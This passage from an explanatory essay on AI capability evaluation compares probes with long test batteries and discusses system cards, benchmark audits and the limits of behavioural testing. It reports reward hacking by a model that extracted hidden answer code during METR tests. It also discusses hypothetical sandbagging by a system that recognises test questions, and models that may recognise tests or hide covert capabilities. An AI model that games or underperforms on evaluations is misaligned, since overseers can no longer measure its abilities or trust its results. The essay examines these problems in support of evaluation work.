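| Cost | Almost nothing beyond ordinary use | Tens to hundreds of queries per ability, plus the work of calibrating or rating the probes | Often weeks of work, with paid experts and trials with people |
| Coverage | Whatever the user happens to ask | Many abilities, mostly through short tasks | A few domains in depth, including long tasks |
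| Comparability | Poor, because every user asks different things | Good if the systems answer items on a shared scale | Good while the tasks, harness and scoring stay the same |
| Access needed | An ordinary account | An ordinary account, preferably with a fixed version | Often a version without safeguards |
| Uncertainty | Rarely stated | Standard errors, which depend on the statistical model | Usually clear for single scores, much less so for the final judgement |
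| Resistance to gaming | No fixed questions to train on, but one impressive answer can mislead | Fairly good if the probes are private and varied | Poor for public questions, better for private tasks whose records people inspect |
| Decisions it can support | Low-stakes everyday use | Choosing between systems, noticing changes, deciding what to test next | Release and safeguards, together with other evidence |

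The categories overlap. ADeLe, for example, is a fixed battery whose demand ratings turn its results into a map.

### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form impressions of a model. They asked participants recruited online to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, and the survey collected 18,972 examples.

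For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds and concentrated the survey on those. On new pairs, BERT predicted whether people would change their estimate with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a prediction based only on whether the first answer was right. So people generalise in fairly consistent ways. They also seem to react more to failures than to successes. On random pairs, BERT's predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

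These habits can mislead people when a model has a combination of abilities that a person wouldn't. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do all arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who trusts the first model only with arithmetic sees no mistakes. If she trusts the second with all of mathematics, it will fail every single-variable calculus problem she gives it. She gets more wrong answers from the second model even though it is at least as good on every question.

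Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly calculated an economic quantity but got a short sum wrong. It also tracked one footballer's position through a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical question about a teammate.

The researchers then scored how well people's expectations would match the results of eight models, using BERT's predictions in place of new participants. The score for one question is

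*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the person's estimate of the chance that it answers correctly. The weight α sets how much wrong answers count compared with right ones. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when her estimate is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to between 0 and 1.

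GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold, 0.569, and the worst at the 99% threshold, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes are serious. But the best score at the 99% threshold was only 0.392, from Alpaca, one of the weakest models. Nearly the whole score at that threshold comes from questions the model gets wrong, so the scores imply that people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering correctly on the questions it fails, and Alpaca about 61%. A gap that small, based on 500 sampled pairs and BERT's predictions about people, could easily be noise. The study is fairly good evidence that GPT-4's failures were at least as hard to foresee as a weak model's, but poor evidence that they were harder.

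All eight models are now old, and Vafa and colleagues note that people may generalise differently as they learn more about language models. Participants also saw only one answer, whereas the yeast evaluator has seen hundreds. Her impression may be more accurate than theirs, or she may just be more confident in it. To find out, she could estimate the chance that the system will pass each new probe and write it down before scoring. She could then check her predictions for calibration and discrimination, as researchers do with a system's predictions about itself.

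### A battery for one dangerous domain

Developers report their own batteries in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and risks when it comes out. The biology part of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 combined several kinds of test:

- Knowledge questions, which are cheap and easy to repeat but don't show whether the model can use what it knows.
- Long virology tasks, which test whether it can keep a piece of work going over many steps.
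- Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how useful it would be.
- Uplift trials, which compare people working with the model and people working without it.

Each kind makes up for a weakness in another, but none is conclusive alone. Even Hong's laboratory trial left a very wide range of possible effects. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give enough help to require stricter safeguards under its policy, so it released the model with them.

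For its newer models, Anthropic distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability, CB-1 (making known weapons) and CB-2 (making novel ones). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic based this judgement largely on a comparison with the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2.

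Comparing a model with its predecessor saves work, but small differences can accumulate over several releases. If each of five releases scores 3 points higher than the one before, the fifth scores 15 points above the model that experts originally examined, even though no release differs much from the last. Anthropic's argument is better than a comparison of total scores because Anthropic identifies particular weaknesses and checks whether they remain. The argument still depends on how well Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1.

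*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of that earlier decision, describes evidence mainly from red-teaming by experts and non-experts. Mythos 5.1 fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. The reviewers agree that it probably doesn't reach CB-2, but note that the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

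The reviewers also suspect that Anthropic underestimated the model on an automated task involving RNA sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model was limited to one million tokens. The reviewers estimate that the humans had 2 to 10 times more resources. They recommend giving the model more computation, or showing how its score changes with the amount of computation. If the score is still rising at the limit, the result understates what the model can do.

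The step from scores to a verdict is usually the hardest to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the safety policies of 12 companies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The grades cover written promises, so a company's practice could be better or worse.

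Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) updated the company's threshold for novel weapons, so verdicts from before and after the update may not mean the same thing. Because these reports weigh capabilities together with safeguards, a company can judge a model more capable without judging its release more dangerous. An outsider has to check the company's claims about both.

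Outside testing helps, though its scope can be narrow. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks during ten business days of access. It examined whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic but did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. For chemical and biological risks, the reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision found no sign that Anthropic had asked any third party to check its assessment.

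### When the battery is at fault

A careful protocol doesn't help much if the tests are wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of software-repair tasks on which Barkan and colleagues tested models' confidence. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

About 82 problems had flawed tests, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI had picked out problems that models found hard, so the flaws are probably less common in the rest of the benchmark. If the flawed tests rejected every correct solution except the expected one, a perfect programmer who had never seen the expected solutions would score at most about 84%. A model could score higher by remembering them. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a very high score could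 partly reflect memory.

Adaptive testing only partly protects against faulty questions. Hofmann and colleagues found that it tends to avoid mislabelled ones. But if a problem's test rejects every correct solution, every model fails and the problem just looks extremely hard, so someone has to read it to find the mistake.

Another common failure is saturation, when the best models pass nearly everything. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are saturated and that the company now relies on impressions. That may be too harsh, since specialists can give reasons for their judgements and others can challenge them. Still, a saturated battery leaves the decision to informal judgement, which batteries are meant to limit.

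A model can also make a measurement unreliable by cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

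According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, though the longest tasks in the battery take a person about a day. Leaving those attempts out removed some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

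Short probes avoid some of this trouble, because a unit conversion with no tools gives the model no software to exploit. By November, the problem affected more than one model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR tracks are also getting harder to measure.

### What queries alone cannot establish

A system that was only a table of the right answers to every test question would pass the whole test and be able to do nothing else. Another system could recognise the test questions and answer them badly, but answer everything else with great skill. No set of results, from a map or a battery, can rule out both systems without some assumption about how a system behaves on questions nobody asked.

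An evaluator can deal with the first system by writing new questions after the developer has finished training. The second is harder to rule out because, even if she makes her probes resemble ordinary requests, she can't prove that the system can't tell the difference.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests of behaviour can establish a lower limit on a system's abilities but never an upper one, because a failure may only show that the evaluators didn't find the right method. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of a certain type. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% when given one attempt at each, and all of them when given several.

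Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for human misuse, where evaluators only have to be better than attackers at eliciting the model's abilities, as in Redwood Research's comparison of contractors with lone terrorists. Access to a version without safety training, or permission to retrain the model, would give evaluators a further advantage. Barnett and Thiergart think this approach could work in principle, but they consider current evaluations too weak for it. It also fails if an attacker obtains the weights, or if a state puts as much effort into elicitation as the evaluators did.

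They could take this reply further, because failing to find an ability can be strong evidence that the model lacks it, even if it isn't proof. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% estimate that the model has a dangerous ability. If her methods would reveal such an ability 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers her estimate to about 2%. If they would reveal it only half the time, her estimate falls to about 11%. But she rarely knows how likely her methods are to reveal the ability. Researchers can estimate this by training abilities into models, hiding them and seeing whether evaluators find them, but a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

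The argument is weakest for an AI system acting on its own, because evaluators can't train it to reveal an attack method that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's August report lists related limitations: its models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and they may recognise tests more often. Access to a model's internals or unedited reasoning can provide further evidence. For example, OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR didn't have to judge the model from its final answers alone.

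### An auditor with 500 queries

Suppose a university wants to know whether its laboratories should use the yeast evaluator's system or a rival. It hires an auditor, who has an ordinary account and a budget of 500 queries for each system. One agentic task can take dozens of model calls, so he can't run a battery of long tasks. A map suits him better, provided that he can get calibrated probes for the abilities that matter. He might divide the queries like this:

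1. **Identity (40 queries).** He asks one-word questions and compares the answers with a trusted fingerprint, to make sure he is testing the advertised model.
2. **Main abilities (240 queries).** He gives 60 adaptive probes for each of four abilities, such as reading protocols and planning schedules.
3. **Failures and refusals (100 queries).** He rewords the probes that the system failed, or keeps the skill and changes the subject, to find out why it failed.
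4. **Reliability (60 queries).** He repeats 20 passed probes three times each. A system with an 80% chance of passing a probe would pass all three repeats only about half the time.
5. **Unplanned probes (60 queries).** He follows up surprises and tries tasks that nobody put on the list.

If the probes match the system's ability well, 60 of them give a standard error of about 0.17 when they discriminate strongly (*a* = 1.5) and 0.34 when weakly (*a* = 0.75). He could detect a large difference between the two systems but not a small one. Before running the 240 queries, he could use published scores to predict which abilities are likely to differ. BenchPress's median error of nearly 5 points is small enough for that purpose.

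He can't use the same 500 queries to certify that failures are rare. If the system passes 60 representative probes of one kind without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence. Even if he used all 500 queries on that kind of probe and saw no failures, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%. To show that the system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, he would need about 3,000 passes in a row.

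His report should therefore recommend one system for particular jobs and list what remains untested. If both systems plan well but handle long protocols badly, he can recommend that the university pay for a two-week trial with real records before anyone relies on either. The same 500 queries are not enough to conclude that a system couldn't help with a weapon.

### A developer deciding on a release

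A developer with a new model needs a battery because it has to justify its decision to people who weren't there. It also has much better access to the model than the auditor does. Anthropic, for example, ran its simulated influence campaigns on a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training, so that refusals wouldn't hide the model's ability. The developer should fix the core tests, budgets and the results that would trigger stronger safeguards before it sees the scores, so that it can't decide afterwards that a worrying score doesn't count.

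Small probes are still useful while the model is in training. Suppose experts judged that the previous model couldn't replace a specialist because it was overconfident about its technical advice. The developer writes 50 harmless probes of that weakness and gives them to every new version. The previous model gave suitably cautious advice on 20 of them, and the new one does so on 35. The difference is 30 percentage points with a standard error of about 9.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer can no longer rely on the previous model's result to argue that the new one couldn't replace a specialist, and should have its experts examine technical advice first.

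A map can also lead the experts to examine the wrong ability. Suppose the developer measures 12 abilities, each with a standard error of 0.3, and asks the red team to examine the one that appears to have improved most. Even if none of the abilities had improved, the largest apparent gain would average about 0.5 units. The developer should first confirm the result with fresh probes, which cost far less than a week of the experts' time.

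A developer should be able to add a test to the battery when a probe gives a worrying result, but it shouldn't drop a core test because a probe gives a reassuring one. Without that test, the developer would lose the comparison with earlier models and might miss a danger that the probes never covered. If it keeps the core fixed and changes a smaller part of the battery as the map changes, it can get comparable results and still investigate something new.

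Suppose the red team then finds that the new model gives good advice on most laboratory problems but still can't plan a long project. The developer could release it with stricter safeguards, delay it, or test long projects further. The map helped the developer choose what to test, but the developer still has to decide how much remaining risk to accept. Afterwards, it can turn the harmless problems that separated the two models into new probes, ready for when it starts training the next model.
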